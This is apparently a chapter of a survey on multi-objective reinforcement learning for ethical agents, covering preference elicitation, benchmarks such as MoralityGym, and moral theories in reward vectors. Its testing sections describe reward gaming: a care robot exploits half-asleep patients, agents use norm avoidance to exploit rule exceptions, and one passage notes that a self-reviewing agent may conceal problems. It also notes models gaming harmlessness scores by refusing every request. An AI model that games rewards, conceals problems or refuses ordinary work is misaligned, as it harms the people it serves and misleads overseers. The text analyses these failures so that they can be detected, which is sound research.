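After training, people can compare real options. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, survey methods that help people explore such sets, from visualisation to data mining, and find them scattered across many fields. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Reduce the front to a few policies that differ in ways people care about.
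2. Describe each policy by its consequences, in familiar units.
3. Ask the person to compare two policies, drop the loser, and repeat with the next one until one is left.
4. Deploy that policy, and record who chose it, from which options and why.
5. Review the choice on a fixed date, or sooner if the results surprise anyone.

For the care robot, the hospital might drop P2 because the robot insists on 8.8 doses in ten under it and so behaves much as it does under P1. The committee then sees descriptions of the remaining policies instead of scores. For P4, the committee might read that the patient takes seven doses in ten and the robot insists on about five and a half.

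With its minimum of 0.4 on autonomy, or four doses in ten, the committee prefers P3 to P1, then P4 to P3, then P4 to P5. These three comparisons show that P4 is its favourite without assuming that any set of weights matches its priorities.

The recorded reason helps people choose again when circumstances change. If a software update offers a policy with scores of (0.75, 0.42), a later committee that knows about the four-dose minimum will see that the new policy serves the same purpose better, while one that knows only that P4 won three comparisons will have to start the decision again.

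### Policies with similar scores

The first two steps are harder than they look, because policies with the same scores can behave very differently. Suppose two robots both score (0.7, 0.45), but one leaves the evening doses to the patient and the other obeys whoever argues loudest. A committee that sees only the scores can't tell them apart.

Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Trade-offs* that two water-management policies might have similar expected totals but very different risks of disaster. Their method runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five states where the choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For the care robot, such a state might be a patient refusing a heart drug rather than a vitamin tablet. The method then groups policies with similar scores and key states, so people can study a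 few groups instead of every policy. It outperformed a standard clustering method in four test environments.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, look for cases where the Pareto front is misleading because neighbouring policies behave differently. They record 50 episodes of each policy and train a neural network to place similar episodes close together in a space of behaviours. They then average each policy's episodes into one position. If two neighbours on the front are far apart in this space, the system flags them for a person to inspect.

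The first test used a version of the submarine game with treasure on both sides of the starting point, so that neighbouring policies on the front could head in opposite directions. Two related measures of whether policies with neighbouring scores also behave similarly, where 1 means that they do, came to 0.51 and 0.47. Both were about 1 in a version where the treasures lay along a smooth curve. In a naval setting, the policies that go left might cross forbidden waters, and the scores would not show it.

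Mone and colleagues then tested simulated robots with 80 and 160 policies. Both robots scored about 0.95 or more on the two measures, so neighbouring policies usually behaved alike. But in one flagged pair for the second robot, a one-legged hopper, one policy threw its torso forward with large, abrupt movements, while its neighbour stayed upright and moved smoothly. For the first robot, the differences between flagged policies were hard to see on video. A flag is therefore a reason to compare the two policies, and Mone and colleagues leave people to judge whether the difference matters. Their evidence comes from watching the videos, so it doesn't yet show that the flags help people choose better.

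### Five questions about one weight

Asking a person to compare policies directly takes one fewer question than there are policies, which is too many when there are 160. If the designer has a model of the person's priorities, one answer can rule out many policies at once.

Suppose a nurse's priorities fit a weighted sum, with an unknown weight $w$ on compliance. The designer asks whether the robot should insist on $X$ more doses if that means the patient takes $Y$ more. Each dose counts for 0.1 on either objective, so she says yes when $wY > (1-w)X$, which means

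$$w > \frac{X}{X+Y}.$$

Each question tests the midpoint of the range that remains. If her true weight is 0.7, the questions go as follows:

| Question | Extra doses insisted on | Extra doses taken | Weight tested | Answer | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.625 | Yes | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 | 0.6875 | Yes | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
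| 5 | 23 | 9 | 0.71875 | No | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

Every answer halves the range, so five answers leave (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of it. The fifth was unnecessary here because the fourth had already ruled out every weight below two thirds, and any weight above that selects P1. Asking only whether it is worth insisting on two more doses to get one more taken would have been enough. Questions that separate the available policies are therefore more useful than questions that measure the weight precisely.

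Halving the range depends on consistent answers. Someone who answers each question correctly nine times in ten has a 59% chance of getting all five right. If the nurse gets the first question wrong and the rest right, the range ends at 0.469 to 0.5, and the robot follows P5 instead of P1. Repeating the first question at the end would expose the mistake.

The calculation also depends on linear weights. The committee with the four-dose minimum would need to know how many doses the patient already decides on before answering. Even a nurse with a steady weight of 0.7 should see what P1 does before anyone deploys it. If she is appalled that the robot overrides every refusal, the weighted sum was a poor model of her priorities.

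### Elicitation with real people

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that asks people to compare options, because they find it unnatural to rate things in numbers and their ratings may change with their mood. The system estimates how much the person values each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It treats answers as noisy, so a contradictory answer shifts the estimates without permanently ruling anything out. It then shows the option with the largest expected improvement over the best so far.

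Because the method doesn't assume a weighted sum, it needs help at the start. Zintgraf and colleagues begin with a guess that the person cares equally about all the objectives, then drop it after the first few questions because keeping it would restrict what the system can learn. They also add comparisons without asking the person, such as that any real option is better than one with the worst possible score on every objective.

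The group compared several ways to ask people what they prefer. In the existing approach, the person compares two options, then compares the winner with a new one. In the ranking approach, the person places each new option in an ordered list. If P4 beats P1, P3 and P5 in turn, the first approach leaves the order of the three losers unknown, while a ranking gives the full order. Ranking led to better models of what people wanted, and participants in a user study liked it most. Placing an option in a long list takes more mental comparisons, so the advantage may shrink as the list grows.

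Zintgraf and colleagues also used the method in a traffic regulation project with the city of Amsterdam. This is better evidence than most systems of this kind have, but traffic regulators are used to trading one measure against another, which patients and nurses may find harder.

Officials controlling an epidemic must also weigh harm to public health against economic losses. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) considers it feasible to set a weight directly when both are measured in the same unit, for example when economic losses are measured by the damage they do to public health. Otherwise, it calls choosing a weight "not easy and sometimes unrealistic". Its tool computes the best policy for each of several weights, simulates the results, and shows policymakers the range of likely health and economic losses under each policy. They then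 choose the next action and can choose again at the next decision.

Choosing repeatedly lets officials respond to events, but it also allows inconsistent trade-offs like those that left the care robot's patient with less of both compliance and autonomy. Showing officials the trade-off they accepted last time would help them stay consistent.

### Asking while the agent works

Chaput and colleagues have people make the choice during the agent's daily operation. They test this in a simulated energy grid where each agent manages a building and decides how much energy to draw from its battery, the local grid and the national grid. The four ethical objectives are the occupants' well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

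The agent first learns a set of actions, some good at one objective and some good on average. It scores each action on each objective as a share of the best possible result. The user sets minimum scores and can accept more than one combination, such as at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. If an action meets any of these combinations, the agent proceeds without asking. Otherwise, it treats the situation as a dilemma and consults the user.

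For each dilemma, the user picks an action and defines a *context*, the range of conditions (such as certain hours and amounts of available energy) in which the agent should repeat that action. To keep the menu short, the system removes dominated actions and then any action almost identical to another. This cut the options from 45 to an average of 16 and then 4.

In a run of 10,000 steps, the agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. The only user was one of the authors, so the test shows little about whether other people could use the system. According to the thesis chapter, the minimum scores were so high that no action ever met them, so every step counted as a dilemma. The system therefore used the 42 answers to settle the other 9,958 dilemmas automatically, about 240 for each answer. The experiment did not measure whether the user would have agreed with those decisions.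 A context that is too broad would hide such disagreements.

If the minimum is too low, the agent asks too rarely. When several actions meet the minimum, it still takes the one with the highest plain sum of scores. The thesis chapter recommends erring on the high side, since too many questions are a nuisance but too few can lead the agent to act against the user's wishes.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose to ask nothing at all. Their agent starts with a default policy and, like the apologising agent, switches when a person's expression or tone of voice suggests displeasure. It can keep a preferred policy for each user and return to it when that person comes back. One version of the update changes the weight on objective $i$ by

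$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i,$$

where $\hat{\zeta}$ measures the reaction (below zero when the person is displeased), $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the change and $\tau_i$ is a threshold.

Suppose the care robot has insisted on every dose, so the observed autonomy reward is 0 and the ideal is 1. With $\alpha_i$ = 0.1 and $\tau_i$ = 0, a displeased patient with a reaction of −1 raises the weight on autonomy by 0.1. But a patient who only grimaces at the taste of the medicine raises it by the same amount. A patient who smiles because a visitor has arrived, with a reaction of +1, lowers the weight by 0.1, and the robot will override that patient more readily next time. People who give such signals may not know that they are choosing anything, which weakens the argument from legitimacy.

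Harland's group has not yet tested the proposal and acknowledges several of its risks. An agent that reviews its own conduct may conceal problems, so it should explain each change. It can correct itself only after misbehaving, and changing policy may not make up for the harm, so the group suggests it also make amends. The agent could move to a neighbouring policy on the front at each step, which would look steadier to the patient but take longer to reach a distant policy.

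### Framing, speed and blame

The wording and reference points in a menu can influence the choice. "The patient takes seven doses in ten" and "the patient misses three doses in ten" describe the same policy, but a committee may react to them differently. The interface in the thesis chapter marks the average of the options, so if most of them use a lot of energy, a fairly wasteful one looks moderate. A designer can show both wordings and leave out the average, then check whether the answers change.

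Zintgraf and colleagues show people only achievable options, because impossible ones could bias them and raise unrealistic expectations. The thesis chapter warns that users who know what the machine can do will "reduce the desirable to the automatable". Both concerns are reasonable. A hospital could first ask the committee what good care would look like, then show it what the robot can do, and record the gap for the engineers to work on.

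A deeper objection is that the questions may create the preferences they are supposed to measure. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that each user already has a utility function, but a committee member may never have thought about overriding refusals before the first question. Defenders can reply that people normally form considered views by thinking through cases, and Chaput and colleagues see a benefit in users possibly discovering dilemmas they had overlooked. This reply is convincing only if people's final preferences don't depend on the order in which they consider the cases. A hospital can check this by giving two halves of the committee the same questions in different orders.

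Some decisions come too quickly for the agent to ask a person, or at a bad time, such as three in the morning. The thesis chapter suggests that the agent then act by default, taking either a random action or the one with the best average score, and save the question for later. Neither default suits the care robot, since a random choice gives patients no reason for overriding their refusal, and asking a person was meant to replace averaging. The hospital should choose a default for each drug in advance. Accepting a refusal is sensible when the patient can safely take the dose in the morning, and waking a nurse is better when they can't.

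Handing over the choice can also shift blame onto someone who never saw the real alternatives. The hospital dropped P2 from the menu, but a committee with an autonomy minimum of 0.1 would have chosen it. The agent's training also limits the menu. When Chaput's group tried 20 sets of weights on the actions their agents had learned, every resulting policy scored only about 0.2 on the environmental objective, so no user could have picked a policy that did well on it. The person who chooses is responsible for the choice, but those who trained the agent and removed options are still responsible for the menu. To make this division clear, the record should include what they removed and why, and the committee should be able to bring any option back.

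### Users who disagree

Storing a policy for each user works when people come one at a time, but one robot may have to serve a whole hospital ward at once. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* considers people who state different preferences, such as saving one adult and one child over saving two adults. It proves that there may be no compromise between such statements, or several. One response is to let the machine reason about the disagreement. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), advisers do this by weighing arguments about each stakeholder's norms.

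Another approach is to simplify the group's decision. Kim et al., in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider a family of rules that runs from averaging everyone's scores to looking only at the worst-off person. They compute a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every rule in the family. The group still has to decide how much to favour the worst-off, but it can do so by comparing the few policies in the portfolio.

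Voting on the list can fail to produce a clear winner even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a nurse ranks the policies P1, P4, P5, a patients' representative ranks them P4, P5, P1, and a lawyer, who thinks patients need a predictable rule, ranks them P5, P1, P4. Two of the three prefer P1 to P4, two prefer P4 to P5, and two prefer P5 to P1. If the committee compares two policies and puts the winner against the third, whichever policy enters last will win, so the person who sets the order decides the outcome.

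The committee can reduce this risk by agreeing on a voting rule before it sees the options, for example one that counts full rankings and specifies how to break ties. It can avoid the vote if the robot can follow a different policy for each patient. The hospital would then set limits, perhaps excluding P5 for drugs that are dangerous to miss, and each patient would choose from the remaining policies.

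## Testing the agent

Whether a committee or a patient chooses the care robot's policy, they rely on measured scores. But a developer can report excellent scores for a robot that staff would not want on any ward.

### Three common measures

Researchers often summarise a set of policies in one number. One such number is the *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that the researcher picks. With two objectives this region is an area. For the care robot, with a reference point of (0, 0), one moves up the autonomy scale and multiplies each stretch by the highest compliance still available there:

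$$0.12 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.632.$$

Another measure, *expected utility*, averages the best available score over a range of weights. If every weight $w$ on compliance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, P5 is best up to two thirds and P1 above that, so the average is

$$\int_0^{2/3} (1 - 0.5w)\,dw + \int_{2/3}^{1} w\,dw = \tfrac{5}{9} + \tfrac{5}{18} = 0.833.$$

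| Set of policies | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.632 | 0.833 |
| P1 and P5 only | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| P2 to P5 | 0.632 | 0.813 |

Removing P1 does not change the hypervolume, because a policy that scores zero on autonomy covers no area above the reference point. Removing P2, P3 and P4 does not change the expected utility, because no weights select them. However, a hospital that requires an autonomy score of at least 0.4 would lose the policy it wants.

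Both measures are also computed from averages, so they can understate improvements in an agent's worst episodes. In the Craftax game, adding the agents trained on the per-episode criterion raised the hypervolume by only 6%, although their worst episodes had about half as many violations as those of a comparable weighted-sum agent.

A third approach is to count violations for each objective. Suppose the hospital wants patients to decide on at least four doses in every course and to take at least six. If each decision is independent, the shares of courses that break each rule are as follows:

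| Policy | Patient decides on fewer than four doses | Patient takes fewer than six doses |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100% | 0% |
| P4 | 0% | 7% |
| P5 | 0% | 62% |

The counts separate the policies clearly, but a missed heart drug counts the same as a missed vitamin tablet. The counts also depend on what the detector records. Craftax's built-in achievement flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. For *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a detector that counts every death, and checked it on a policy that never attacks and one that always does. Their rule on proportional force still measures distance, not threat, so killing a distant creature that is already shooting counts as an unprovoked attack.

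### MoralityGym

Rosen and colleagues built MoralityGym to test agents on ranked moral norms. Each norm has four parts: a label for a pattern of behaviour, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far a policy shows that pattern, a mark that the pattern is required or forbidden, and a rank. For a required pattern, the policy's score is the measure itself. For a forbidden one, it is 1 minus the measure. With the scores $M_1, \dots, M_k$ listed from the most important norm to the least, the overall *morality metric* is a weighted average:

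$$\frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge i} w_j\Big).$$

Here β is the smallest score difference that should count. With β = 0.01, a gain of 0.01 on one norm outweighs the largest possible gain on all the norms below it. For two norms the weights are 200 and 1, and for six norms the top weight is about 21 billion.

In the dilemma where the agent can do nothing (five deaths), divert the trolley (three) or push a bystander (one), suppose the ban on personally harming someone ranks above reducing deaths:

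| Act | Score on personal harm | Score on deaths | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Divert the trolley | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Push the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

The order is correct, but saving two lives changes the metric by only 0.002. A score near 1 therefore shows little more than that the agent obeys the top norm, so readers need the scores for each norm, which Rosen and colleagues also report.

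The benchmark has 98 dilemmas, with different numbers of people, animals and robots on eleven track layouts. Some have several trolleys and levers, and in others the agent can sacrifice itself. The agent can move, wait, pull a lever or push whoever is next to it. It earns 100 for reaching its goal, loses 100 if it is harmed, and loses a little at each step. A separate moral cost records violations. For most norms, this cost applies only to the first violation in an episode, so once an agent has pushed one person, breaking that norm again adds nothing to the cost, although further deaths still do.

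The experiments used four rankings. The first puts harm to humans at the top, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. The second adds the agent's own safety, just above that of other robots. The third keeps the first's order, but for each group it puts the ban on personal harm above reducing the number harmed. The fourth adds the agent's safety to the third.

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents. One acts at random, another trains only on the task reward, and a third trains on the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost. The last two try to earn the task reward while keeping the moral cost at zero. PPO-Lagrangian does this by adjusting the size of the penalty during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) does it by restricting each change to the policy. The table shows the published metric averaged over the layouts used for each ranking.

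| Ranking (number of layouts) | Random | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm (6) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Least harm, with own safety (2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Personal harm first (3) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Personal harm first, with own safety (3) | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The fixed penalty performed best in all 14 combinations of ranking and layout. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random behaviour in 13 of them. Where the agent's own safety was at stake, the fixed-penalty and CPO agents protected people almost perfectly but often sacrificed themselves, while the agent trained only on the task mostly protected itself.

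The best-performing agent used a weighted sum whose weights already encode the ranking, which fits the earlier result that a large enough ethical weight can reproduce a strict priority. It was also trained on the same norms and weights used to score it, so its success shows that the signal is learnable but not whether the norms are right. The constrained agents had a harder target because no policy can bring the cost to zero when every option breaks some norm, and this may partly explain their poor results.

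Rosen and colleagues note that lexicographic methods have rarely been benchmarked, but they didn't test any lexicographic agents or any others that learn from a reward vector. MoralityGym therefore doesn't yet show whether keeping the objectives separate helps. The main results also leave out how often the agents reached their goals.

### What other studies use as tests

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, covers work published before 4 January 2024. The search returned 605 results, and the review gives both 62 and 48 as the number of papers kept. Thirteen used multi-objective reinforcement learning. Most did not state an ethical theory, so the reviewers had to infer one. Readers cannot check a claim that an agent is ethical if the paper does not define "ethical".

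The review sorts 34 papers by their test problem. In ten, the agent moves around a world while pursuing conflicting goals, as in the civility game, and seven concern the fair sharing of resources. Six have forbidden or preferred situations, which the reviewers often found hard to distinguish from ordinary safety problems. Only two use what the reviewers call moderately sophisticated simulations, one of a smart electricity grid and one of financial markets. The rest are one-off examples, including one about patients' consent to treatment.

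Few teams used the same test problem. Teams generally compared their agent with one that ignored ethics, which is a weak baseline, and seldom with another ethical design.

Some work from 2025 and 2026 improves on earlier testing. The Craftax study compared several ethical methods, and MoralityGym gives different teams a common set of problems. Dargasz compared ethical embedding with an agent that reasons about moral duties, using the bridge problem. This required extending code written only for the civility game. Dargasz adds that ethical embedding needs an accurate list of the environment's states, and that extending it to random environments would increase the already heavy computation and lose the formal guarantee.

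Some studies have also involved real people. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports two of them. In one, an agent picks apples on a 6 × 6 grid divided into orchards with different owners. In the other, participants decide whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve, given who would be harmed. More than half of the participants in the first study were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, so they resemble patients more than engineers do. But the grid is no bigger than those in earlier studies, and the car makes only one decision, while a care robot makes ten in a single course.

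### Checks for a false success

An agent can follow a rule because it never had a reason to break it. To check for this, a tester can train a second agent without the ethical reward and count its violations. In Craftax, such an agent killed harmless creatures in 95% of episodes, but the dilemma on proportional force failed the check. In MoralityGym, training on the task reward alone produced worse moral scores than random behaviour in 12 of 14 combinations, so most cases pass.

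The random agent also helps show when a high score means little. It scored 0.955 in a dilemma where the agent could push someone, pull a lever or sacrifice itself, probably because an agent acting at random rarely pushes anyone at the critical moment. A score of 0.9 there is therefore weak evidence that a method works. Testers should also report how well the agent did its job, because a care robot can avoid overriding anyone by never leaving its charging station.

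A new method should also have to beat a well-tuned weighted sum. A weighted sum can reach the best trade-offs between average return and average violations, so if a new method seems to beat it on those measures, the weighted sum was probably badly tuned.

Agents should also be tested under changed conditions. Ghasemi and Crowley propose evaluating whether an agent's good conduct lasts when incentives or partners change, and whether the agent resists gaming the reward. Theirs is a position paper without experiments. The two kinds of change need different tests. An agent that has stopped learning won't react to a new reward, so the tester should put it among unfamiliar patients or other machines. An agent that is still learning also needs a test in which the designer changes the reward, for example by raising the reward for speed, and trains it for longer. In the civility game, doubling the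 reward for arrival was enough to make carelessness the best policy.

If people can adjust the weights, a tester should try settings on both sides of every point where the agent switches policies, such as two thirds for the care robot.

Results also vary by chance between training runs, and those from MoralityGym and Craftax come from only three runs per setting. Singh and colleagues retrained their per-episode agents from scratch on different hardware, and the strict agents' returns were within 0.3 points of the original ones. Other studies would benefit from the same check.

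### When the reward itself is wrong

These measures cannot detect a fault in a reward if they score the agent with that same reward. Suppose the care robot learns that patients agree to anything when half asleep, and starts offering every dose at five in the morning. The patients take all ten doses and the robot never insists, so it scores (1.0, 1.0).

This policy dominates the other five. Every set of positive weights selects it, as do ranking the objectives in either order, any threshold, and maximin. The hypervolume rises from 0.632 to 1, the maximum. An algorithm that computes the Pareto front will discard P1 to P5 before the committee sees them, leaving only the policy in which the robot wakes people up.

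Scoring each objective separately still helps people spot suspicious results. If patients take only half of their doses when asked honestly, an autonomy score of 1.0 with perfect compliance is suspicious, and a single total would hide which score had jumped. But testers need to know what scores honest asking produces. A safer check uses a measure that is not used in training, such as asking patients in the afternoon whether they remember agreeing.

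Alcaraz studies a form of gaming called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent keeps to the letter of a rule by bringing about one of its exceptions. In a version of Pac-Man, the character must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the best policy is to seek out orange ghosts. In another example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers, then speeds. A count of violations would be zero in both cases.

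His remedy estimates several quantities separately and ranks them. The basic version first avoids violations, then avoids breaking any rule that the agent itself has put out of force, and only then collects reward. Alcaraz compared the methods on six small problems without randomness:

| Method | Problems with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise the reward | 1 of 6 |
| Basic ranking | 4 of 6 |
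| Ranking that also counts goals reached and prefers compliant routes to them | 5 of 6 |
| Ranking that also excuses an exception triggered on the way to a legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

Keeping the quantities separate made the fix possible, but the improvement came from adding an entry for the agent's responsibility, which someone had to think of first. The six problems were also designed to cover the cases in Alcaraz's definition, so they can't show how the method handles a loophole that nobody has described.

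### Agents built on large language models

Neither MoralityGym nor the Craftax study includes an agent that runs on a large language model. The evidence on language models discussed so far concerns what they write and whether people can adjust it. It doesn't show how a model behaves over many steps when a rule conflicts with its goal.

A model can describe the right conduct and then act otherwise. It may say that a robot should accept a patient's refusal, but if it is put in charge of a ward's medicines and told to get every dose taken, it might ask the same patient four times. A useful test would therefore score the model's actions, separately for each objective and each patient, and compare the results with those of a version that had no ethical training.

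Trolley problems are a poor test of an ethical agent, because language models were probably trained on thousands of discussions of them and may repeat a familiar answer. Testers would need unfamiliar dilemmas, several wordings of each instruction, and tasks long enough for the model to find its own exceptions to the rules. Component rewards also need scrutiny, since a model can get a perfect score for harmlessness by refusing every request.

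## Whether a reward vector captures disagreement between moral theories

An agent can pass every test its designer sets and still act wrongly according to someone who holds a different moral theory. The designer might add that person's concerns to the reward vector, but whether this works depends on what the two theories disagree about.

### What moral theories disagree about

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that any moral theory within a very large class can be represented by specifying which properties matter in a given context and how they matter. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the entries in the reward vector represent what matters, and the weights and combining rule represent how it matters. Moral theories also disagree about what should be morally judged, which limits what an entry can score.

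| Disagreement | Example | Part of the framework that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Whether an animal's pain matters | The entries in the reward vector |
| How much it counts | Whether a death is as bad as ten injuries or a hundred | The weights |
| How to combine the things that count | Whether a gain for one person can make up for a loss to another | The combining rule |
| What to judge | Outcomes, acts, motives or character | The information each reward depends on |

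Disagreements about what matters morally are the easiest to represent. Someone who cares about animals can ask for an entry that tracks animal pain, and someone who doesn't can give that entry a weight of 0.

Disagreements that seem to be about how much a harm counts are sometimes about how to combine harms. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100 makes ten injuries as bad as a death, which does not match intuition. Scoring a death at −1,000 would satisfy a critic who thinks a hundred injuries are as bad as a death, but not one who thinks no number of injuries is, because that critic objects to adding injuries up at all.

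What matters can also vary with context. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Dietrich and List's approach, observes that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, although politeness is not a property of the biscuit. A reward can reflect this if the state includes the relevant circumstances, such as how many biscuits are left.

### One vector, three choices

Adding more entries to a reward vector does not settle a dispute about how to combine them, as an invented case shows. A hospital robot arranges physiotherapy for two patients, Ana and Ben. It can get them an extra session only by falsely telling the booking office that the case is urgent. The vector has one entry for each patient's health and another that gives −1 for each lie.

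| Option | Ana | Ben | Lies | Total health | Lowest health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, and give Ana the whole session | 10 | 2 | −1 | 12 | 2 |
| Lie, and split the session | 6 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 5 |
| Tell the truth, and get no extra session | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

A utilitarian who counts only health adds up the two patients' scores and gives Ana the session. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls compares the options by their lowest score and splits the session. This is a loose use of Rawls's view, because he argued that social institutions should favour the worst-off and was not writing about single decisions. Someone with a strict duty not to lie ranks the third entry first and tells the truth. All three accept every number in the first three columns and disagree only about the rule that combines them.

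Weights can reproduce the effects of some of these rules. If each lie counts as a loss of more than 5 units of health, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum also tells the truth. It also splits the session if Ben's health has a weight of 1.5 and Ana's a weight of 1. But if Ana and Ben swapped places, an agent with the same weights would give the whole session to Ben, whereas the Rawlsian would still split it.

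The designer could add the lowest health score as a fourth entry to represent the Rawlsian's concern. Somebody then has to choose the weight this entry gets when it is added to total health. If the weight is above one third, the robot splits the session, and if it is lower, the robot gives the whole session to Ana. Any such weight is a compromise that neither the utilitarian nor the Rawlsian believes in.

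### Several respects in which an act can be good

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that separate entries still represent moral thinking better than a single reward does. They distinguish several groups of moral terms. "Right" and "wrong" do not come in degrees, and every act is one or the other. "Good" and "bad" come in degrees and leave room for neutral acts. Reasons for and against an act also vary in strength. A reward is a number, so it can measure how good an act is or how strong a reason for it is, but it can't represent that an act is right. An act can count as right only because it belongs to the policy that is best overall.

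With a single moral reward, an act can be good in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast this with choosing between a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, and a run, which is uncomfortable but healthy. A reward vector can represent pleasantness and health separately. Knoks and Slavkovik count this as a strength of the approach of Rodriguez-Soto's group, though they object that it classes the agent's own task as a moral value.

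Knoks and Slavkovik find a similar confusion in a Pac-Man experiment by Noothigattu and others. The agent switched between a policy for scoring points and one learned from demonstrations in which Pac-Man did not eat ghosts. But the rewards learned from the demonstrations mixed the game's own goals with the intended moral penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore conclude that there was no principled basis for calling any of the behaviour moral. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping task rewards out of the moral entries, so that a tester can score the agent's conduct separately from its success at the task.

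Even a well-separated vector leaves out why something is a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. A utilitarian and a Kantian could use the same reward here, though the utilitarian thinks the deaths are a reason to donate because they are bad consequences, and the Kantian because ignoring them fails to respect people's dignity. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", meaning that theories with the same verdicts can still differ.

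The missing explanation matters when the robot meets a case nobody has scored. A designer who penalises lies because they damage trust may exempt a lie that protects a surprise party, while one who thinks lying is disrespectful may not. An engineer who knows only that each lie has a penalty of −1 cannot tell whether to program that exemption.

### Restating a duty as an outcome

Philosophers can often restate a moral theory about duties as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts, which they call *consequentializing*. This narrows the apparent gap between duties, which apply to acts, and reward maximisation, which seems to concern only results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of the view that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wants people to obey the Ten Commandments. The restated theory ranks outcomes in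 which the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes in which the agent does not. This works because the outcome includes the act itself as well as its effects, just as a reward can depend on the action.

One general method ranks the outcome of every act a moral theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The philosopher Seth Lazar restates his duty-based theory in a similar way so that he can use decision theory when the facts are uncertain. A designer of a learning agent wants much the same thing. But the method starts from the theory's verdicts, so it can encode a theory for an agent without showing what the theory implies in a new case.

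Constraints are a harder test. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* defines a constraint as a ban on a type of act that applies even when breaking it would stop two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. For example, Abe should not break his promise even if doing so would prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one. The standard solution gives each agent its own ranking of outcomes, in which its own broken promises matter more than other people's.

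A reward function can easily express agent-relative constraints, because the designer can penalise only what the agent itself does. A robot penalised for its own killings but not for other people's has no reason to kill one person to stop a murderer from killing five. The constraint disappears if several robots share one reward that counts all their violations. One robot would then break its own promise if doing so stopped two others from breaking theirs.

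Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that theories that give different people different aims are not consequentialist, since there is no single good that everyone should maximise. Portmore thinks constraints fit better within a consequentialist framework than within the usual alternative. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the robot behaves the same way whether or not its theory counts as consequentialist.

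### Duties over time

The robot's own future violations are harder to handle, because an agent that adds up its violations will lie today to avoid several lies tomorrow. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes consequentializing as letting value depend on the time as well as on the agent. A designer could do this by ranking honesty first and giving it a discount factor of 0, so that the robot considers only whether its present act is a lie. The standard definition uses a single discount factor for all objectives, so the designer would first have to relax it.

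With a discount factor of 0, nothing would stop the robot from making promises that it cannot keep, because making a promise breaks no duty. A conscientious person avoids making such promises. The designer can add another entry just below the top one, with ordinary discounting, that penalises all broken promises. The robot then never breaks a promise it could keep now, and among the remaining acts it chooses those that lead to fewer broken promises later.

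*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* also describes an absolute ban on lying as roughly the view that each person should assign "infinite disvalue" to their own lies. An infinite penalty makes a poor reward because one lie, two lies, and a one-in-a-million chance of lying would all score minus infinity. A lexicographic ordering with honesty first distinguishes these cases.

Some theories hold that a person can face a choice where every option is wrong. *Bounded Morality* (2026) treats duties as limits on which actions are admissible. Fewer actions tend to be admissible as the agent considers more people and plans further ahead, and eventually there may be none. Brown shows that no ranking of outcomes can make every option wrong, because any finite set of ranked options contains at least one that is no worse than the others, and consequentialism counts that option as right. A reward vector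 keeps some of the information that the ranking loses. If a robot must either lie to Ana or break a promise to Ben, either choice puts a −1 in one entry, so an overseer can see that even the best option violated a duty.

### Permission to do less than the best

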